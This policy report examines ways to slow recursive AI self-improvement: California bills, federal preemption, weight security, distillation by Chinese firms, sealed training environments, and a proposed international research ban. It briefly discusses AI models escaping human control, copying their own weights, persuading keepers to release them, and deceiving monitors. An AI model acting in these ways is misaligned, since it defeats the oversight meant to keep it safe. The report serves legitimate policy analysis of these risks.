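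AB 1, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would strengthen SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier developers. It would treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk and require developers to assess and address such risks before using a model internally or releasing it. State-assigned evaluators would oversee the developers, and the Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. The bill would also strengthen protections for whistleblowers, according to Newsweek.

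AB 1 addresses danger model by model, like the risk thresholds in the previous section, whereas SB 27 slows research without requiring proof that a model is dangerous. If lawmakers gave AB 1's evaluators access to compute records, the evaluators might be able to check SB 27's figures long before October 2028. Another bill by McNerney, apparently SB 13, would require continuous human oversight of AI development by outside evaluators.

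The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports more than a dozen AI bills on the session's first day, including one that would make developers criminally liable if their models escape human control. Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed a major AI safety bill two years ago, now supports new measures. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, does too, but that does not commit him to signing a cap on research. As of December 9, the legislature had not considered the bills.

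### The federal draft that could block them

A proposal in Congress could override much of SB 27. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use or deploy models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

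The compute cap would probably conflict with the draft, since it limits training and experiments, which are part of development. The waiting period is less clear. California could argue that it regulates the use of a finished model, but a company could answer that using a model to build the next one is development. Newsweek says only that the draft could conflict with some of California's proposed requirements for testing and controlling AI development.

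The draft might also end SB 27's reports. Trahan's office says in a document that the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, although the draft doesn't distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The office argues that transparency, auditing and whistleblower protection work better as national standards. State attorneys general could still enforce those standards, but Bonta would be enforcing federal requirements instead of California's limits.

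The federal requirements that Roll Call describes would limit self-improvement much less than SB 27. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would publish how they assess catastrophic risks, protect model weights and respond to serious incidents. They would also have to explain how they manage risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. A company could meet these requirements while immediately using its newest model for research and putting all its spare compute into the next one. Because the draft covers companies based on revenue, not research spending, it would also miss a company that spent billions on research but had nothing to sell.

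Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the current minimum for state AI laws into a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought it offered too little protection to justify blocking state laws.

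If Congress passed the draft in mid-2027, its three-year ban on state rules would last until mid-2030. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, thinks full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027. If he is right, the ban could cover the whole period in which SB 27 was supposed to help, even though it is temporary.

Nobody has formally introduced the full draft, according to Newsweek. A narrower House bill drawn from it, introduced in July, proposes audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Unless Congress passes that bill before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the November midterm elections, although the results could also lead to a federal standard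 and tougher oversight.

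## Can model weights, methods and ideas be kept from spreading?

SB 27 would limit what a large company does with its own chips and models. It would do little about a model or method that has left the company, and a rival outside California could use either without limit. Information controls are meant to stop this spread. They act on four flows and don't all slow the same people.

| What flows | Usual control | Whom it mainly slows |
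|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Security against theft | Thieves, and anyone they pass the model to |
| Algorithmic insights | Not publishing, limits on changing jobs, secrecy between teams | Rivals, and the company itself if its own teams keep secrets from each other |
| Model outputs | Blocking or spoiling suspected distillation | Companies that train on the outputs |
| Contact between a model in training and the outside world | Sealed test environments, no live internet | The developer, slightly |

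The flows also differ greatly in size. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it in a little over two hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the company limited outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights to one megabyte per second, copying it would take more than 11 days, and someone might notice. Anthropic introduced such limits in 2025.

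Such a limit does not stop distillation. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). That is roughly 16 gigabytes of text, which the company sends to paying customers as answers. An algorithmic insight may fit into a few sentences, so an employee can remember it and use it in a new job without copying a file. California, where the largest American developers are based, does not enforce most contracts that stop people from joining a competitor.

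Weights are therefore the easiest of these to guard, but the AI Futures Project thinks American companies are still far from being able to stop a foreign state from stealing them. If so, China may steal a superhuman model that an American company races to build. The project suggests that slowing down while improving security could even lengthen the American lead. A thief would still need chips, however. In the simulations described earlier, a tenfold cut in research compute slowed progress about sixfold, so a thief with a tenth of the leader's compute would fall behind again.

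### Why secrecy slows followers more than the leader

A company that keeps a discovery secret can still use it, so secrecy slows the company only to the extent that it depends on other people's ideas. Suppose four labs each find 10 ideas a year, but some find the same ones, so there are only 32 different ideas in total. Each lab can use all 32 if they all publish, but only its own 10 if they all stop. If progress were proportional to the number of ideas, every lab would then run at about a third of its former speed, much as it would under the 15% compute cap in the worked example.

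The loss is so large because the labs find equal numbers of ideas. If one lab found 25 ideas and the other three found 5 each, again with 32 different ones in all, the leader would lose 22% of its supply of ideas when sharing ended, and each follower would lose 84%. AI research agents could widen this difference, since a leader whose agents find most of its ideas loses little when a rival stops sharing. In the growth model, the leader keeps its own compute and software, so its improvements still feed back into its research, and secrecy doesn't change λ or β.

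Because ideas leak, secrecy slows labs less than these figures suggest. If ideas reach the other labs a year late instead of never, each lab gets its own 10 ideas in the second year plus the 22 it missed in the first, which brings it back to 32 a year. It then stays 22 ideas behind where it would have been without secrecy, but the gap stops growing.

Secrecy inside a leading company can slow it down. If the four labs were teams in one company, and management stopped them from talking to each other, each team would also drop from 32 ideas to 10. Companies accept some internal secrecy to protect their most valuable methods, but they have no commercial reason to accept enough to slow themselves down.

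### How closely followers keep up

Chinese companies and developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, show how much followers can gain from a leader. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet Epoch AI finds that open models lag the frontier by a roughly constant amount, and that Chinese models haven't fallen far behind either.

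Rivals can quickly reproduce a new AI method. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other companies built their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structure, within seven months of its release, although little about it was public. The news that a method works can help rivals by itself, because they then know the effort is worth making. A company can't hide that its method works once it sells a product that uses it.

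But the leaders copy too, by reading the academic literature, studying open models and hiring researchers from smaller companies. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying hasn't replaced their own research. Epoch AI doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

Distillation helps followers more than the leader, who has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI's rough guess is that it cuts the compute needed severalfold, but less than tenfold, with larger savings for narrow skills. The scores of small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 show the method's limits.

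| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA (difficult science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Distilled models may also do better on benchmarks than in general use. A follower that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of tasks probably still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

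In August the AI Futures Project put the American lead at about four to eight months, and estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. These figures, which are judgements rather than measurements, imply that without American models and methods to draw on, Chinese companies would move at between a third and two-thirds of the frontier's pace. Perfect control of information could slow them to roughly that pace. The figures also imply that a slowdown in the US alone would slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and fewer methods to copy.

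### The American advisory on distillation

In September 2026 three US security agencies made distillation a national security matter in a joint advisory (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI) of extracting billions of tokens from American models in millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique, but call these campaigns malicious and describe them as the core of the companies' development strategy.

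The methods described are hard to block. The companies spread requests over many providers and switch to another when one cuts them off. They buy access through grey-market intermediaries known as "transfer stations", which hide where requests come from, and they share premium subscriptions among teams of developers. They also check the quality of answers to detect any that an American company has deliberately spoiled.

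"Billions of tokens" is enough to matter, since 4 billion can distil a strong reasoning model. But the volume doesn't establish how much of a Chinese model's ability came from distillation. Some of the agencies' dates also don't fit as given. They list Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but neither Claude Sonnet 4.5 nor GPT-5 had been released by then. Later updates of the Chinese models might explain this.

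China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson describes distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and says some American firms have disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry promised countermeasures if Washington used the accusations to act against Chinese companies. The spokesperson's description of the technique is fair, but the reply doesn't address the allegation that companies disguised their requests to get around bans on access.

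Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that distillation was in ordinary industrial use. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes one case in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and built 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, and also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Epoch AI's estimate fits the second view better, since a several-fold saving is large but doesn't make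 up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

A Reuters review, reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that Chinese military researchers were training systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. This gives the US government a reason unrelated to recursive self-improvement to control model outputs.

The agencies recommend that American companies watch for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find with each other, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The last measure could harm honest users. Suppose 100 of a company's 100,000 accounts are distilling, and a detector catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the honest accounts. The company would then give worse answers to 999 honest customers, about eleven for every distiller it caught. Safety researchers who send a model thousands of systematic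 questions might look especially suspicious.

A company could keep rivals from distilling its best model by not releasing it. But the company could then use the model for its own research without the public knowing what it could do. Patel's proposal is meant to prevent this by requiring 90 days of public use before a developer can use a model to build the next one. Rivals could use those 90 days to distil the model.

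### Fission research in 1939 and 1940

Physicists faced a similar choice before the Second World War. In early 1939 they learned that chemists in Berlin had split the uranium nucleus. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realised that if each split released more than one neutron, a chain reaction and possibly a bomb could follow. On February 2 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, head of the leading French group, and raised the possibility of not publishing such results.

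The French group published its evidence for the extra neutrons in March. Szilard's group then proposed a general agreement to withhold such results. Joliot-Curie's team replied that the idea was reasonable but too late, because reports of similar American work had already reached the press. Szilard's group gave up and published as well. On April 22 the French group announced that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons (the true number is closer to 2.5). Within days, scientists in Germany wrote to two branches of their government about the possible uses of uranium.

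By the summer of 1940, American physicists had agreed to send papers on fission to a committee before publishing them. The agreement came too late to stop a June paper on element 93, the step before plutonium, but it kept other results out of print. Enrico Fermi's group withheld its finding that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested less pure graphite, got a discouraging result, and relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this secret slowed the German project.

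Halting publication on fission also revealed information. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov searched foreign journals for responses to his own work on fission and noticed that the leading physicists in the field had stopped publishing on it. He inferred that the Americans were building a bomb, and in April he wrote to tell Stalin.

Szilard's first attempt failed because one group could undo it. AI has more groups with more money at stake, so a voluntary agreement on secrecy looks even harder. But the leading AI companies already keep many methods private for commercial reasons, so an observer would learn less from further secrecy than Flerov did. Building a bomb also took more than knowledge. The United States had to build enormous plants to produce the fissile material, and anyone trying to catch up in AI similarly still needs the chips.

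### Sealing off a model in training

The most extreme form of information control would isolate the AI itself. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered a "leakproof" singularity, in which people create advanced AI inside a simulated world and study it there before letting it affect the real one. A leakproof simulation has to block information in both directions. An AI that could talk to its keepers might persuade them to release it, and one that had read human writing could work out how to persuade them.

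Chalmers concluded that a perfect seal is impossible, or at least pointless, because observing the system lets some information out and a system that nobody observes is useless. He still favoured simulated worlds for the early stages, when the AI isn't yet clever enough to escape and people can learn whether it is safe. The seal wouldn't stop self-improvement, because AIs could repeatedly build better ones inside the simulation. It would limit the speed only because everything has to run on the computer hosting the simulation.

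OpenAI adopted a much weaker form of isolation in October 2026. After a series of incidents, it ended internet access for frontier models during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), the company's reasons were the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and internet infrastructure security. Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sealed environments are the main protection during research, and testing and monitoring follow once staff begin to use a model.

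This avoids Chalmers's dilemma by letting some information in and out. Researchers still see the results, and the model can still learn from stored copies of web pages. OpenAI has to build imitations of the websites and tools on which a model would otherwise practise, which may slow training somewhat. The rule mainly protects other people's systems and makes it harder for a model to copy its own weights elsewhere. OpenAI can still use each model to build the next.

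### Limiting what AI systems know

Another proposal would restrict what an AI system knows, rather than what passes between companies. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026), of Pfizer and the University of Tartu, argues for limiting a system's knowledge and control instead of its intelligence. Luuk defines intelligence as how well a system chooses which hypotheses to test, compared with others that have the same knowledge and computing budget. Knowledge is what the system can read with the access it starts with, and control is the set of actions it is able and allowed to take. An intelligent system without knowledge has to run experiments to get it, and without control it can't act on what it finds.

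Luuk models research as a search through a pool of hypotheses, of which a share r is productive. An agent's intelligence b lies between 0 and 1. With probability b the agent picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks one at random. Its chance of picking a productive one is

b + (1 − b)·r

If one hypothesis in ten is productive, an agent with b = 0.1 has a 19% chance of progress at each step and an agent with b = 0.9 has a 91% chance, so the more intelligent one progresses 4.8 times as fast. This ratio rises as productive hypotheses get rarer, but it can't exceed 0.9/0.1, or 9. Each test takes the same time whoever runs it. In simulations where a test took 100 times as long, as it might in a laboratory rather than on a computer, even an agent that chose perfectly needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4.

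Compulsory approvals slowed intelligent agents the most in relative terms. Suppose one agent needs 90 days for a project and another needs 10. If both also have to wait 20 days for permission, the faster agent's advantage drops from 9 times to 3.7 times. Compulsory waiting periods have a similar effect, and the proportional slowdown grows as AI gets faster. Luuk therefore recommends compulsory delays and independent approvals for critical actions, along with careful selection of training data and separate stores of sensitive knowledge.

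The argument is most convincing for dangers that require new physics, chemistry or biology. AI research is mostly digital, and Luuk concedes that digital work is the main exception because tests can be fast and run in parallel. The simulations also give little support for withholding knowledge in that case, since starting with less of it clearly didn't mean a longer search. A perfect chooser that started with 10% of the relevant knowledge finished the digital task in 9.4 units, while an agent with b = 0.9 took 12 or 13 in scenarios where it started with 70%. The scenarios differ in other ways, but the slight difference in intelligence would account for only part of the gap.

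The ninefold ceiling doesn't apply to recursive self-improvement either, because Luuk compares agents of fixed intelligence and assumes that no agent can make a test quicker. In AI research, better software makes the next experiment cheaper, which in turn helps researchers improve the software.

Even so, a knowledge boundary could slow the leading company, which secrecy between companies can't do. If a company kept its newest training methods out of the data and files available to its research agents, the agents would have to rediscover them or work without them. However, the company would give up much of the agents' value. Luuk's model leaves out competition between developers, but a company in a race would be unlikely to accept such a boundary unless its rivals had to adopt one too.

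### What secrecy hides

Secrecy also keeps safety findings from the people who need them. If a lab discovers that a common training method teaches models to hide their reasoning, and says nothing, the other labs go on using it. By the earlier arithmetic, four labs that each make 10 safety findings a year would each have 10 to work with instead of 32. Labs could agree to publish only safety findings, but an explanation of how a model deceived its monitors may reveal how the lab trained it. Compulsory publication of all findings would share the safety findings but also give followers the methods.

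Secrecy also makes outside checks harder. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the company's own research tests, its monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey published only in summary. METR saw some of this evidence through other work with the company. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion, and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, questions and framing. A reader with only the public report would have found that judgement much harder to reach.

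One remedy is to show the evidence to a reviewer who agrees to protect it. Anthropic did this with its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) read the unredacted version and described the redactions in its review, so the public learned something about what was missing without rivals getting the details. But the company chooses what to share and what the reviewer may repeat. Anthropic redacted METR's October assessment to avoid helping rivals, and the redactions also hide the analysis of bottlenecks from California's legislators, who would need it to fill in the blanks in SB 27.

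## Can a line of research be banned?

A research ban is meant to stop anyone from making a discovery, so unlike secrecy, it would slow the leader as well as its rivals. The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards such AI.

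The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models.

### Why limits on chips and training are not enough

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They still include them because a limit on compute alone would not stop better methods from raising capabilities. They see three types of risk in continued research.

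Steady improvement in methods would weaken limits on compute. The compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold a year. On 16 unmonitored H100s, a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP would take about two years, which makes cheating impractical. If methods kept improving threefold a year, a run reaching the same capability would take eight months after one year of progress, 81 days after two and 27 days after three. The coalition could keep lowering its limits, but it would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable anyway. The threefold figure predates the acceleration of 2026. If methods improved tenfold a year, the drop from two years to 27 days would take only 17 months.

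Another risk is a sudden leap in efficiency. By one estimate, the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to almost two years of ordinary progress. A leap of that size would shorten the two-year run to about 100 days, with little warning. The remaining risk is that researchers find a way to build advanced AI without deep learning, the approach behind all of today's leading models. Such a method might need so little compute that limits on chips would hardly affect it.

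Unlike a compute cap or a waiting period, a complete ban would reduce research effort to zero in the growth model, so software would stop improving whatever the values of λ and β.

### What the treaty forbids and who decides

The treaty restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable, or much cheaper in compute
- methods for training AI across many small sites or for getting around the compute limits
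- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The restrictions also cover approaches other than machine learning. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling or robots for specific tasks, remains unrestricted as long as it doesn't advance general abilities.

A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would sort restricted research into "controlled" work, which scientists could continue under monitoring, and "prohibited" work, which they would have to stop. Governments could not fund, host or supervise prohibited work, or help anyone teach or publish it. In an emergency, the head of the coalition's technical body could move the boundary immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Either government could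 block a lasting change, even after a breakthrough that made the old boundary unsafe.

Scher and colleagues sketch six stages as one possible path. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration and begin tracking chips and research. They would next tell each other about large training runs, then negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. The research ban would begin only in the fourth stage. The world would work on making superintelligence safe in the fifth stage and build it in the sixth. This order suits governments that don't trust each other, but it leaves research unrestricted while they build trust. If full RSI begins in 2027, as some supporters of SB 27 think it could, the early stages would probably take too long.

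The treaty has no end date, though a country could leave with a year's notice. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last decades. Before lifting it, governments might require a research field with years of success at giving AI the right goals, broad agreement that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single cautious project under global monitoring. They say a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

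### Where the ban could fail

Suppose a chemist doing unrestricted research finds a way to train a drug-discovery model on a tenth of the usual data. The same method might also make general-purpose AI much cheaper to train. The treaty requires each country to set up a secure system for reporting such accidental discoveries. The reports would go to the coalition's technical body, which must pass on anything relevant to compliance to the American and Chinese governments, so the chemist's method would reach the two governments best able to use it.

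Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs work to exclude things like spellcheckers. A narrower definition would encourage researchers to look for methods just outside its wording. The treaty already has a gap of this kind, because its definition of the methods used to create frontier models leaves out anything that doesn't change a model's weights, such as prompting. Yet according to the commentary on the research ban, the ban should cover improvements in how models run. Scher and colleagues note that a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better.

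A company that paused voluntarily would find it easier to define what research to stop, because it already knows which of its teams work on capabilities. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that it could define the pause by its own teams and projects, move staff to safety and product work, and resume if nobody else paused. A treaty also has to cover universities, startups and foreign laboratories that organise their work differently.

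Governments could also define the ban by what the research achieves. Leicht notes that a speed limit on AI progress would in practice ban the strongest form of RSI, because a company that tried it would break the limit. Nobody would have to decide which experiments to ban. But a company would break the limit only after the research had worked, which may be too late if others can copy the method. Leicht also expects that politicians without a better plan might call in the chief executives and tell them that RSI is banned. California's SB 11 already proposes a moratorium.

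Research that needs little compute is harder to stop. About half of the innovations in the catalogue described in the section on compute caps would have needed no more than eight H100s, and the treaty lets anyone own 16 without monitoring. Inspectors would also read the code for every training run above 10^22 FLOP and check that it used only methods from an approved list, so a group with a secret method could not use it in a large declared run. These inspections would not help if the method were so efficient that it didn't need a large run.

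A government's ability to detect secret research depends largely on how many people it has to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge. Inspectors could interview the companies' technical staff, keep track of where they work and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. Governments could also pay researchers to do something else. From 1994, an international centre funded peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists so that they would not sell their skills. However, Scher and colleagues admit that a search for an alternative to deep learning might involve only a few people and ordinary computers.

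A ban can be useful even if some research continues. In the growth model with λ = 0.8, cutting research effort to a tenth would slow the improvement of methods to about a sixth of its former speed. The improvement that shortens the forbidden run from two years to 27 days would then take about 19 years instead of three, or about 120 years if only 1% of the effort continued. An imperfect ban could therefore delay steady improvement for a long time. It gives much less protection against a leap, because a single small group might make one.

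These figures are based on research effort supplied by people. Scher and colleagues wrote that AI systems of August 2025 didn't obviously seem capable of advancing superintelligence much through their own work. A year later, by Anthropic's own estimate, AI led 26% of the company's AI R&D. A few people with many AI agents could now do work that once took a large team, and interviewing 5,000 researchers would not reveal it. Scher and colleagues warned that once AI could automate much of AI development, governments would have to control what models do as well as how companies train them, and that this would be more invasive. A version of the treaty for 2027 would need such controls from the start, but even they would not detect someone running a downloaded model on 16 private chips.

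The ban would also affect fields that nobody considers dangerous. Scher and colleagues hope for "negligible collateral damage outside of AI", but their restrictions on chip manufacturing make that unlikely. Some of the processes used to make AI chips are also used for phone chips, so halting advances in AI chips would probably slow advances in phone chips. Within AI, the ban could obstruct the safety research that is supposed to allow it to be lifted, since much of that research also improves capabilities. In the United States, limits on teaching and publishing would face free-speech challenges.

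### Three precedents from biology

Biologists and governments have tried to restrict dangerous research before, with very different results.

| Case | Restricted work | Enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Certain experiments that join genes from different organisms | A voluntary agreement among scientists | Scientists kept to the pause, then replaced it with safety rules |
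| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | Experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | The US government withheld new funding | Officials exempted almost half of the projects, then resumed funding with closer review |
| Biological weapons, from 1972 | Developing, producing and stockpiling them | A treaty without inspections | The Soviet Union secretly built a huge programme |

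In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They allowed most of the work to resume under precautions that matched the danger, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. A few experiments stayed off limits, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous organisms. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the approach into rules for the scientists it funded, and it relaxed them over the following years as the danger turned out to be smaller than many had feared.

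Scher and colleagues cite Asilomar as evidence that scientists may agree to prohibitions when they face a new threat they aren't sure they can contain. Many leading AI researchers have raised similar alarms about their own field. But the biologists gave up a few experiments for about seven months, whereas AI researchers would give up the central aim of their field, perhaps for decades. Few laboratories could do the work in 1974, and nobody was yet making money from it. Compliance got worse once laboratories were competing. In 1977 a San Francisco team trying to be first to clone the rat insulin gene used a DNA carrier before the NIH had certified it. AI companies are already competing, with far more money at stake. The biologists also found a way to continue safely within months, by using weakened bacteria, and AI researchers have no equivalent.

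Gain-of-function research gives a virus new abilities, often to learn how a natural strain might become more dangerous. In October 2014, after a series of accidents in federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for projects reasonably expected to make any of three kinds of virus deadlier or easier to spread among mammals. The pause stopped 21 projects at first, but the NIH later exempted ten, including some on preparing for outbreaks. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a special review of the riskiest proposals.

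The work in this case was hard to define, as it is in AI. Officials had to predict what an experiment would produce, and the same experiment could help someone make a vaccine or cause a pandemic. In 2016 the NIH decided that coronavirus work it was funding at a laboratory in Wuhan, China, fell outside the pause, and people still argue about that decision. The means of enforcement would not carry over to AI, because virologists depend heavily on government grants, while private money pays for frontier AI. Withholding grants would mainly stop academics, who are least able to build a frontier model.

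A determined government can hide a large banned programme, as the Soviet Union did under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The convention banned the weapons but allowed work on germs for protective and peaceful purposes, and it did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, helped to administer it and then expanded its weapons programme. Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian drug institutes, provided cover for much of the work, and tens of thousands of people took part. Soviet scientists used genetic engineering to make germs resistant to antibiotics. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after the head of one of the institutes defected to Britain in 1989.

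AI research would be at least as easy to disguise as bioweapons research, because the same people and computers can work on a medical model or a general one. A government might also cheat because it expected a decisive advantage or assumed that its rival was already cheating. The MIRI treaty tries to avoid the convention's main weakness through inspections, interviews, and asylum for people who report violations. Large data centres are also harder to hide than a few fermenters in a drug factory. But the defector came forward about 15 years after the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, and a secret AI project might succeed in a small fraction of that time.

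### What governments have asked for

No government has yet proposed anything close to the MIRI treaty. On September 21, 2026, leaders and foreign ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore. The statement stayed open to other signatories, and Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries a day later in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The published list does not include the United States or China, whose participation the MIRI treaty depends on.

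The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, help with verification and bring countries together when AI crosses a capability threshold. The statement contains no ban, pause or limit on RSI. Its proposals roughly match the early stages in the treaty, and the institution could later run a ban if its members agreed to one.

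The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, called the statement an excellent first step but wanted more. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) repeated a demand by the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urging countries to press companies to limit RSI immediately, until researchers have worked out how to make it safe. Brakel also asked governments to invest in hardware that could verify a later deal between the United States and China. The demand for immediate limits is less drastic than a research ban and could take effect sooner, but it leaves open how much self-improvement a company could continue and who would decide that it had become safe. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) points out that no pause followed the 2023 letter.

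Governments also want the benefits of AI, so they are reluctant to stop it. The September statement warns against widening the gap between countries in access to those benefits. The Prime Minister of Canada's later *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes responsible AI development as an unprecedented driver of economic, scientific and social progress.

### Would the world be worse placed after a pause?

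The general case for a moratorium is that a mistake with superintelligence could be irreversible, while a delay usually isn't. Druzin and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle, together with the right to life, already obliges governments to regulate AI that might cause extinction. Under that principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing action against serious and irreversible harm. But lawyers still dispute what the principle requires, and a duty to regulate doesn't establish that a research ban is the right regulation.

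A pause would also have to bring progress in safety methods or in the ability to judge risk, or developers would face the same danger when it ended. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, says safe development depends on both of these and on the ability to hold back AI. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. The AI Futures Project would therefore pause AI R&D as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed, it would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

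Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it believed otherwise.

Leicht argues in *Press Play To Continue* that even people whose main concern is catastrophe should oppose a pause, because conditions are favourable now. Democracies control the supply of advanced chips, several companies compete, and there is little unused compute that could cause a sudden jump. In a comment on *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, Leicht adds that a pause could destroy these advantages. Investors would pull out and companies would put their chips to other uses, but governments and companies would still know that advanced AI was possible. They would look for another way to build it, perhaps in secret and without the international supply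 chain that makes today's AI visible. Leicht also expects the politically likely version to be a pause by the United States alone, without the parts that safety advocates care about.

*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* argues that a pause is meant to buy time to improve the situation, not to pick another path for AI development at random. It adds that a lead for democracies is worth much less if a race to superintelligence probably ends in extinction whoever wins. It also predicts that American security officials would strongly oppose a pause by the United States alone, and that the president would veto it or negotiate an international pause instead. Leicht considers that a very specific prediction to rely on, especially under the current administration.

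Other critics fear that a pause would never end. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that governments would extend it by default, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI isn't hiding its intentions. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that recent progress depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a very long halt is unlikely because people would hardly forget a technology with such large benefits. The MIRI treaty gives some support to the fear of an endless pause, because lifting its ban depends on a consensus that may never form, and its two leading members each have a veto.

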